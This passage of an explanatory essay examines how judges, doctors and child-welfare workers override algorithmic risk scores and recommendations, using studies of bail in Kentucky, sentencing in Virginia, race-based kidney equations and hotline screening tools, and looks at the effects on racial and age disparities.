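Most judges already knew the risk levels, so better predictions alone probably don't explain the recommendation's effect. Albright attributes it to judges' reduced liability for mistakes. A judge may face public anger and lose an election if someone they release commits a crime, but is seldom found out for setting money bail needlessly. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law, the legislature could take some of the blame for a lenient decision that went wrong.

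Suppose money bail always leads to jail, and a judge counts the blame for a released defendant's crime as 10 units of harm and keeping someone in jail as 2. The judge will be lenient when the risk of a crime is below 20%, because 20% of 10 is 2. If a recommendation halves the blame to 5 units, the judge will be lenient up to a risk of 40%, even though the judge's predictions haven't changed.

Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason, and either motive would produce the same rise in lenient bail.

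Evidence from Virginia gives some support to the liability explanation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a risk score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average after courts adopted it. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, but they also consider that it may have changed judges' beliefs about the risk.

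### Kentucky's racial gap

If liability matters, the same recommendation may protect some judges better than others. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the two groups' rates had been almost equal before the law, at 31% and 30%. Afterwards, white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with identical scores.

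Black defendants had higher scores on average, so even if judges had followed every recommendation, there would have been a gap of 3.3 points across all defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and judges' departures from the recommendations account for about six points of it.

Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect between Black and white defendants came from differences between judges, as in the example of Judges A and B. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 points in the Black share of the judge's defendants. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expected less political protection from the recommendation. But the relationship between the Black share and judges' responses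 loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about city courts may explain it.

The April 2025 version omits the results by race without explanation. The omission doesn't show that they were wrong, and Albright's 2024 version cites earlier work by Megan Stevenson on the same law that found a similar pattern between courts. Still, the racial gap comes from a superseded draft, unlike the 30% to 40% effect, which is in the current one. Albright's CV listed the paper as under revision for a journal in December 2025.

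### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In July 2002, courts across the state began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences on facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. The sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, for anyone who scored below a cut-off.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The score still influenced their decisions, since people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it. But judges became stricter with high scorers as well as more lenient with low scorers. Overall incarceration did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

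Judges also treated people with the same score differently. In the *Online Appendix* to their published paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared sentences while holding more and more facts equal. The percentages below are converted from their estimates, with any sentence shorter than two weeks, including no jail time, counted as two weeks.

| Facts held equal | Black defendants' sentences, compared with others' | Under-23s' sentences, compared with older defendants' |
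|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Also the sentence in the state's guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Also the judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| Also a second risk score that uses race | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The guidelines sentence reflects the offence and the person's record, so these facts may explain much of the initial racial gap. Differences between judges explain a little more. About half of the gap remains when Black defendants are compared with other defendants sentenced by the same judge.

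Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across Virginia, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. The racial gap did grow in the courts where low scores had the most influence. Judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac point out in another 2019 version of the paper that judges had favoured white defendants before the tool existed. In Kentucky, by contrast, there had been almost no gap before the recommendation. Unequal adherence alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a tool has made a disparity worse.

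Making judges follow the tool would not reliably have narrowed the racial gap in incarceration, because Black defendants had higher scores. The appendix simulates full adherence in four ways. Compared with the old system, the change in Black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to white defendants' ranges from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.4.

A later study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia also found uneven overriding. Judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail disproportionately often for Black defendants, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), a summary of work by Yi-Jen Ho. Black offenders were 6% less likely than otherwise similar offenders to get an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The recommendations did reduce the sentencing gap between men and women,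 whom judges had traditionally treated more leniently.

### Leniency for the young

Uneven overriding can also protect a group from a harsh tool. Young people reoffend more often, so Virginia's score gave them more points. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame.

Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool raised the chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and sentence length by 12% for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants. When they simulated judges always following the tool, the increases were 15 points and 53%. Four alternative simulations in the appendix put the increase in incarceration between 8 and 16 points. Judges' discretion therefore prevented at least half of the increase in incarceration for young defendants, and perhaps nearly three-quarters.

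Part of this leniency may have been a response to shorter criminal records rather than to age. A 40-year-old with the same score as a 20-year-old probably has a longer record, so a judge who cared mainly about records would give the 20-year-old a shorter sentence. But the table above shows almost the same difference after accounting for the guidelines sentence, which depends partly on the record.

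Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so judges who refuse to jail people for being young give up much of the tool's potential to reduce reoffending. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. They also argued in 2019 that economists may have mistaken this leniency for bad prediction, and so overestimated how many errors judges make.

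Judges may be less protective of other groups. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* summarises a study in which risk information may have led judges to treat a defendant's poverty as a reason for jail rather than leniency. Poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and a risk score focuses the judge on the likelihood of another crime. In other settings, discretion has reduced racial gaps, as it did among child welfare workers in Pennsylvania.

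### Hiding the protected trait from the algorithm

A common way to make an algorithm fairer is to remove a protected trait such as race or sex from its inputs, as American laboratories did with race in the equation that estimates kidney function. If the algorithm decides alone, two people who differ only in that trait will then get the same result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows why this can fail when a person who can still see the trait makes the decision.

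Suppose an employer wants to estimate how applicants would score on a skills test. Groups A and B are the same size and average 62 and 58, but the employer believes they average 60 and 40, a gap of 20 points instead of 4.

An algorithm that ignores group membership predicts 60 for everyone. The employer had expected an average of 50, so the prediction shows that applicants are better than expected, but it contains no information about the difference between the groups. If the employer weights the prediction and the earlier belief equally, the overall estimate rises by 5 points. The estimates for the two groups become 65 and 45, which are still 20 points apart.

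An algorithm that uses group membership predicts 62 for Group A and 58 for Group B. The employer, whose own estimates are 60 and 40, gives the two sets of estimates equal weight and moves to 61 and 49. The gap between the groups falls from 20 to 12.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Employer alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Algorithm alone, without the trait | 60 | 60 | 0 |
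| Algorithm alone, with the trait | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Employer using the algorithm without the trait | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Employer using the algorithm with the trait | 61 | 49 | 12 |

Removing the trait narrows the gap from 4 to 0 when the algorithm decides alone, but widens it from 12 to 20 when the employer decides. It also makes the employer's estimates less accurate. With the trait included:

final gap = *w* × true gap + (1 − *w*) × believed gap

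Here *w* is the weight the employer gives to the algorithm, 0.5 in the example. Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for algorithms trained on enough data. The result depends on the person overestimating the true gap and being willing to learn. An employer who believed there was no gap would learn of one from an algorithm that included the trait and start treating the groups differently. The true gap may come from past discrimination, in which case an institution might not want decision-makers to act on it. The law may also forbid using the trait.

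Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 online participants to guess how well people had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for similar people. Some saw an average that combined men and women, while others saw separate averages. With combined averages, participants rated women lower than men, although women had done better. With separate averages, the difference in ratings was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

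This fits the theory, but the analysis is preliminary and the reason for the bias was more complicated. Gillis and colleagues found that participants who saw combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. These participants instead misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores for each sex. Separate averages made the ratings of these matched profiles more accurate but widened the difference between the sexes, in favour of women.

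### Fairer rankings for job candidates

Another approach is to keep the trait and use it to rank an underrepresented group higher. Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021) by simulating hiring on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Participants acted as employers and chose from ranked lists of candidates, some of which were adjusted to place underrepresented candidates higher. The adjusted rankings generally improved these candidates' chances, but how much they helped depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

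Adjusting a ranking changes which candidates employers notice, but it may not change the preferences that also affect whom they hire. Suppose an employer who needs furniture moved considers only the first five names on a list, and an adjusted ranking raises the number of women among them from one to two. If the employer chooses among the five at random, the chance of hiring a woman rises from 20% to 40%. If the employer thinks only men can do the job, the chance is zero under both rankings.

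### Telling bias from private information

Officials may override more often for one group because of bias or because of private information. In the first example, officials denied leniency to 20 people in Group 1 and 35 in Group 2. They may have known of a real warning sign, such as a threat to a witness, in each of those cases. Or they may have needed less evidence to deny leniency to someone in Group 2. Either explanation would produce the same override rates.

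One way to investigate unequal treatment is to account for facts that officials could see. Stevenson and Doleac did this in Virginia with a second risk score, which used race and a wider set of facts than the official one. Including this score made almost no difference to the gap between Black and other defendants' sentences, which suggests that Black defendants' longer sentences did not reflect a higher risk that the score could detect. But no analysis of records can account for what a judge noticed in court if nobody wrote it down. Some recorded facts may also reflect bias, for example if prosecutors bring more serious charges against one group for the same conduct.

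Outcomes can provide evidence about whether judges had useful unrecorded information. In Ho's study, about 14% of people reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, compared with 26% when the judge chose jail instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending, but the same figures could mean that judges recognised riskier people whom the tool had missed. Jail might also have made people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, partly because people in prison have less opportunity to commit crimes. Even if judges had useful unrecorded information, it would explain the racial gap only if it justified more overrides for Black defendants. To check that, we would need the reoffending rates broken down by race.

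A stronger design uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases ten more people per 100 in each group than a strict judge. If four of those ten commit misconduct in Group 1 but only two in Group 2, the strict judge was detaining safer people from Group 2, which suggests a double standard. Equal numbers would suggest the same standard for both groups. The comparison assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would. It can also miss bias if police are quicker to arrest people in Group 2, because their recorded misconduct will overstate their risk.

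Researchers can remove private information by giving officials identical case files and randomly changing only the person's group. Any average difference in decisions must then come from how officials respond to the group. Researchers can also change what the algorithm reveals, as Gillis and colleagues did. A mistaken belief about a group should weaken when people see accurate information about the group, but dislike of the group probably would not. In both designs, people may decide differently than they would if their decisions affected a real defendant or applicant.

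## When an algorithm is corrected and decisions do not change

Correcting a biased algorithm may not change an institution's decisions if people have the final say. They may not act on the corrected output, or they may keep habits they learned from the biased version. If developers then train the next version on those people's decisions, the bias can return. Researchers have studied the response to corrected output with hospital data and the habits with laboratory experiments, but the claim about retraining still rests mostly on argument.

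### A kidney equation that used race

Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The result is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function.

For about two decades, the most widely used American equations also included race. One published in 1999 raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, and its 2009 successor raised it by 16%. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the adjustment to the belief that Black people have more muscle on average, which they call a misconception.

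The adjustment could delay a transplant. Patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney when they begin dialysis or when their eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's eGFR was 18 without the adjustment, the 2009 equation raised it to 20.9, which was too high to qualify. The patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3. For someone losing two points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 meant a delay of about 1.4 years.

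In 2021, two professional societies recommended a new equation that leaves out race. According to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024), validation studies found that the equation's estimates were too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. Still, lower estimates should lead doctors to notice kidney disease in Black patients earlier. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a projection that national adoption would reclassify 584,000 Black adults as having a more advanced stage of disease and lead to 41,800 more referrals to kidney specialists.

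### Referrals at Stanford

In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) looked for additional referrals at Stanford Health Care, which switched equations in December 2021. Their records cover 547,194 adults, 24,373 of them Black, who had a relevant blood test between January 2019 and September 2023. Software calculated the new estimates automatically, so doctors didn't have to do anything differently to get them.

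The researchers fitted a trend to the quarterly referral rates and allowed the rate to shift as the new equation came into use over nine months. They used this model to estimate the rates with the new equation and what they would have been if Stanford had kept the old one. The table gives both estimates for Black patients, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Quarterly rate per 10,000 Black patients | New equation | Old equation kept |
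|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 34 (29 to 39) | 38 (28 to 53) |
| Visits to a kidney specialist | 188 (175 to 201) | 189 (165 to 218) |

The intervals overlap, and the referral rate was slightly lower under the new equation, although people had hoped it would rise. But the data can't establish that the equation had no effect, because only about 39 of the roughly 11,700 Black patients who visited Stanford in an average quarter got a referral. The estimated ratio of the new referral rate to the old one is 0.84, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.23, so the new equation could have reduced referrals by as much as 43% or increased them by as much as 23%.

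Even if referrals did stay flat, doctors may not have been ignoring the new estimates. The kidney clinics may have been full. The median wait between referral and visit rose from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, which could have led doctors to refer only the sickest patients. Adjusting for the wait hardly changed the ratio (0.84, compared with 0.85 without the adjustment), so capacity is probably not the main explanation. It cannot be ruled out, because the wait roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022, just as the new equation came into use, which makes their effects hard to separate.

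The new equation seldom moved a patient across a threshold for referral, which may matter more. It lowered Black patients' eGFR by 10% on average and moved 18% of their measurements to a more severe stage, but 55% of those moves were from stage 1 to stage 2, the two mildest. Guidelines commonly advise a referral when eGFR falls below 30, where stage 4 begins. Only 6% of the moves crossed that threshold, or about 1% of all measurements from Black patients. That is still roughly 750 measurements in 21 months, but people with failing kidneys have frequent blood tests and often see a specialist already, so the number of patients newly due for a referral must be much smaller.

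Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and high blood pressure when they decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Marika Cusick said in Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that decision-making "is not guided by eGFR alone". A doctor can accept the lower eGFR and still reasonably conclude that the patient doesn't need a referral.

Cusick and colleagues did not observe whether doctors overrode the software. It gave doctors an estimate of kidney function rather than a recommendation to refer, and the researchers counted referrals without seeing how doctors used the estimate. Some doctors may have ignored the new estimates or added the old 16% back themselves. Others may have used the estimates correctly for patients whose care didn't need to change. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could study Black patients whose eGFR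 is below 30 by the new equation but above 30 by the old one, and check whether doctors referred more of them after the switch.

### A correction that hospitals had to make

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US organ waiting list, left less to doctors' discretion by banning race-based eGFR from transplant decisions in July 2022. The ban helped future candidates, but many Black patients already on the list had started accruing waiting time later than they should have.

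From January 2023, the OPTN therefore required every kidney transplant programme to search for evidence that the old equation had delayed its Black candidates. The evidence was a past test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but 20 or below without it. A programme that found one had to apply to move the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test. Programmes had a year to do this for all eligible candidates and certify that they had finished.

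*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that 13,528 patients had corrected waiting times after the first year. The median correction was 1.7 years and the longest was 21 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years, so the correction gave many patients a large part of the waiting time they needed. All 230 active programmes certified that they had finished, although the OPTN counted only 12 that had done so halfway through the year.

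Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied transplants up to June 2025, by which time 21,119 candidates had received corrections. They found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (interval 3.5 to 7.0) when the rule took effect, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, so a general increase in transplants is unlikely to explain the rise.

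The rate for Black candidates then declined slowly. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the rate later flattened because the policy made up for a past injustice, which it could do only once. That may be part of the reason, but the rate for other candidates declined at the same pace, which suggests a cause that affected everyone.

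The July 2022 ban may also have changed who joined the list. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that the share of Black candidates who joined before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% in the two years before the ban to 28.6% in the two years after. These patients generally qualify for waiting time once their eGFR falls to a fixed threshold, so the increase may mean that doctors acted on the new estimates where they directly affected eligibility. But the second period overlaps with the waiting-time corrections, and without the same figures for other groups we can't rule out a general trend towards earlier listing.

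A mandatory correction still depends on the people who carry it out and the records they can find. At Northwestern University's transplant centre in Chicago, staff searched by hand the records of 274 Black candidates whom the national system had flagged. Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of them got waiting time back, while 104 did not because the centre had no qualifying test result. Some of those 104 probably had old results at another clinic or a commercial laboratory. The other 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Obayemi and colleagues cite two other hospitals where 26% and 54% got time back.

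Comparing the OPTN rule with Stanford's switch doesn't prove that limiting discretion made the difference. Once a programme finds the right test result, it can calculate the new waiting time with simple arithmetic, whereas a referral depends on many facts about the patient. The corrections to waiting time were also large, often more than a year, while the new equation typically changed a Black patient's eGFR by a tenth. But the OPTN specified what had to happen to each affected patient, and Stanford only gave doctors a different number. A corrected place on the list still helps only if staff don't skip the patient when they offer kidneys out of order.

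### Habits learned from a biased system

Doctors who spent years reading race-adjusted estimates may have formed an impression of their patients' health that a new equation wouldn't erase. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether each tissue sample showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The other half had the opposite rule. Some participants saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. People without the AI seldom got these samples wrong.

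In the second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 online volunteers, some participants lost the AI's help partway through. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples on which the AI was biased.

| Group | Errors in first part | Errors in second part |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either part | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
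| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its error after the researchers turned the AI off. In Experiment 2, their error rate roughly halved but was still more than three times that of people who had never used the AI. In Experiment 3, it hardly fell. Practising alone first did not prevent the error either, as that group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the researchers turned the AI on.

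Vicente and Matute consider that these participants may have learned the AI's bias or may only have been slow to start paying attention again. Responses to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the first explanation. The instructions gave no right answer for these samples, and participants had never seen the AI classify one, so inattention alone should produce random answers. But in Experiment 3, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet.

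Noticing the errors did not prevent the effect. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

The experiments don't show how long such a habit lasts, because people completed both parts in one session. The participants were volunteers working on an invented disease, so they had no medical knowledge with which to judge the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute also removed the AI, whereas a hospital that debiases an algorithm replaces it with a better one. If staff had learned the old bias, they would then override correct recommendations. Seeing those recommendations every day might also help them unlearn the bias, which these experiments could not test.

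*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later used the same task to test a remedy. Some students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group was given no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed less of the wrong advice and picked up less of the bias. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased also reduced the bias that people acquired.

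The protection was incomplete. In a third experiment, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without it. Participants read the warning before they used the AI, but a hospital that discovers a bias after five years can't warn its staff in advance. Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether telling people about a bias afterwards undoes what they have learned.

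### When overrides train the next model

Developers can build a habit of overriding into the algorithm by training it on people's decisions. Singh and colleagues' proposal to learn from clinicians' overrides would do this deliberately. Each time a doctor rejects a recommendation and chooses another action, the system would record that the doctor preferred that action for that kind of patient. Developers would then train a model to give higher values to the preferred actions. Companies already train language models on people's preferences between answers in much the same way.

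The following example is reasoning about how such a system could learn a bias, not a result from a study. Suppose a corrected algorithm recommends a specialist for 100 patients in each of two groups, and every patient would benefit. Because of habits from the old system, doctors accept 80 of the recommendations for Group 1 but only 40 for Group 2. In its simplest form, the training assumes:

probability that a doctor accepts = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

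Here *d* is the value of referring the patient minus the value of not referring. Training fits *d* to the doctors' decisions, and the best fit is ln(acceptances ÷ overrides).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected algorithm recommends referral | 100 | 100 |
| Doctors accept | 80 | 40 |
| Doctors override | 20 | 60 |
| Learned value of *d* | ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 | ln(40 ÷ 60) = −0.41 |
| Next model's recommendation | Refer | Don't refer |

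The doctors created a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups. The next model would widen it to 100 points, recommending referral for everyone in Group 1 and nobody in Group 2, because it would apply the doctors' majority decision in each group to every patient in that group. If developers hid group membership from the model, it would learn from 120 acceptances and 80 overrides and continue to recommend referral for all 200 patients. But if the records include addresses or clinics that differ between the groups, the model could learn much the same bias from those.

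Singh and colleagues would give more weight to overrides by clinicians who seem more capable, so that inexperienced doctors don't teach the system to drop a good but difficult treatment. They recognise that this could worsen a bias that clinicians share, which they call *amplification bias*. Suppose experienced doctors handle half of the Group 2 patients and override 35 of 50 recommendations, while less experienced doctors override 25 of the other 50. Counting each experienced doctor's decision three times raises the share of overrides from 60% to 65%.

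The weights could also become circular, because the system would estimate doctors' capability partly from how well its current model predicts their decisions. Once the model had learned not to refer Group 2 patients, the system would give more weight to the decisions of doctors who shared that bias, because they would look more capable than doctors who still referred those patients.

As a safeguard, Singh and colleagues propose checking each new model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. This could expose the bias, but the selective-labels problem makes the check difficult. The records show how Group 2 patients fared without a referral, not how they would have fared with one. Singh and colleagues also point out that some patients change insurer or get care elsewhere, so their outcomes never reach the system.

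A bias that passes this check may become hard to find. If the model stops recommending specialists for Group 2, doctors have no such recommendations to accept or override, and nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. Singh and colleagues call this the *no-self-correction problem* and note that override rates would be low and the system would appear to be working well. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model rates poorly, comparing its advice with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

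Some evidence suggests that outdated practice can also enter a model through training data other than doctors' overrides. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models asked how to estimate kidney function often gave answers based on the abandoned race-based equations. The likely source is years of medical text that treated those equations as standard.

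Training on overrides could also remove a bias. If doctors had regularly disregarded the race adjustment before 2021 and referred Black patients earlier, a model trained on their decisions could have learned to do the same. Developers therefore need to know whether the overrides were right before training on them, and they can't determine that from the overrides alone.

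## When human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors

Most of the evidence so far counts against overrides, but people sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. An estimated 10% of bail judges, for example, outperform their risk score. Some of the best evidence comes from child protection hotlines, where workers who receive a report about a child decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. A needless visit can traumatize the family, and a wrongly dismissed report can leave a child in danger.

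### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate some child welfare reports, such as those of sexual abuse. The tool is for less serious reports, which the county may investigate or dismiss, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). It searches county records on everyone connected with a report, including earlier reports, criminal history and use of public mental health services, and displays a score from 1 to 20.

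The version in use until 2018 contained two models. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and the other the chance of another report about the child. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

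For about the first year and a half, some scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros. A family with several earlier reports could therefore get the score of a family with none. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. It would be unethical to show hotline workers false scores on purpose, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how workers respond to them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

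The workers had taken some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, the reviewers followed wrong scores less often. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but 43% of those marked because of the fault, even though every such override needed a supervisor's approval.

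Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

The workers could see two things that the faulty score missed: what the caller had said and the family's history, which was still correct in the county's records. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start work after such a tool is introduced would do as well.

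The workers may not have known that anything was wrong with the scores. The screen showed a single number and none of the inputs, so they could not see the false zeros. But someone who reads the file, forms a view and gives the score only a little weight will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. In the study, a wrong score is one that differs from the model's intended output, which can itself be wrong about a child.

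Automation bias can take two forms. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a pilot who relies on cockpit alarms and stops checking the instruments. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the hotline workers avoided omission errors when scores were too low. The workers made slightly more commission errors when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases, so their review reduced but did not eliminate the damage from the fault.

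### The racial gap in Allegheny County

The same workers also investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than they would have by following the score alone. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions up to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every case the tool labelled high risk, meaning a score of 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the revised figures for discretionary reports.

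| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they investigated only 47% of these children, while the rule would have investigated about 59%. A stricter cut-off would have produced a smaller gap, but probably not one as small as the workers'. The mandatory flag covered only 26% of children, and even with that flag the gap was 11.7 points.

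To learn how workers made these decisions, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. Most thought the tool scored families with long public records too high. Families that use public mental health services have county records of it that families paying for private therapy don't have. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with many past reports and over 50 uses of public services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The score was very low, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

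Because Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies, discounting such records would narrow the racial gap even if workers never thought about race. Some said they didn't look at race, while five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. These interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had shown participants figures on the racial gap, which may have influenced their explanations.

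Random overrides would also have narrowed the gap, so a smaller gap does not prove that workers recognised which scores were biased. In the original data, the gap was 20 points under the rule and 9 points under the workers' decisions, which departed from the rule for about 36% of children. Reversing a random 36% of the rule's decisions in each group would have cut the gap to between 5 and 6 points.

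Showing that the overrides were good requires knowing whether they were accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as right if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a dismissal as right if neither happened. The score alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the revised data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer conclude which was more accurate.

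The measure has problems in any case. An investigation can lead to a removal, since only the agency can remove a child. A divorced parent may also report the other out of spite. Workers said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a drunk carer, not trying to predict a removal within two years.

It is also unclear whether the tool changed the racial gap. In the revised figures, the gap was nearly the same before and after the tool was introduced, and Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect. But Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. None of the three studies suggests that workers adopted the much larger gap in the scores.

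### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies are retrospective and had no random assignment. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home. The score summarised the family's history and did not include the new allegation. Consulting it was optional, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

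Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which depend much less on the agency's decisions than removals or new reports do. They combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies, into one index, counting visits from 30 days after the report. With the tool, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). Visits for injuries fell by 21%, which narrowly misses that threshold (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. They had chosen the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not how to combine them.

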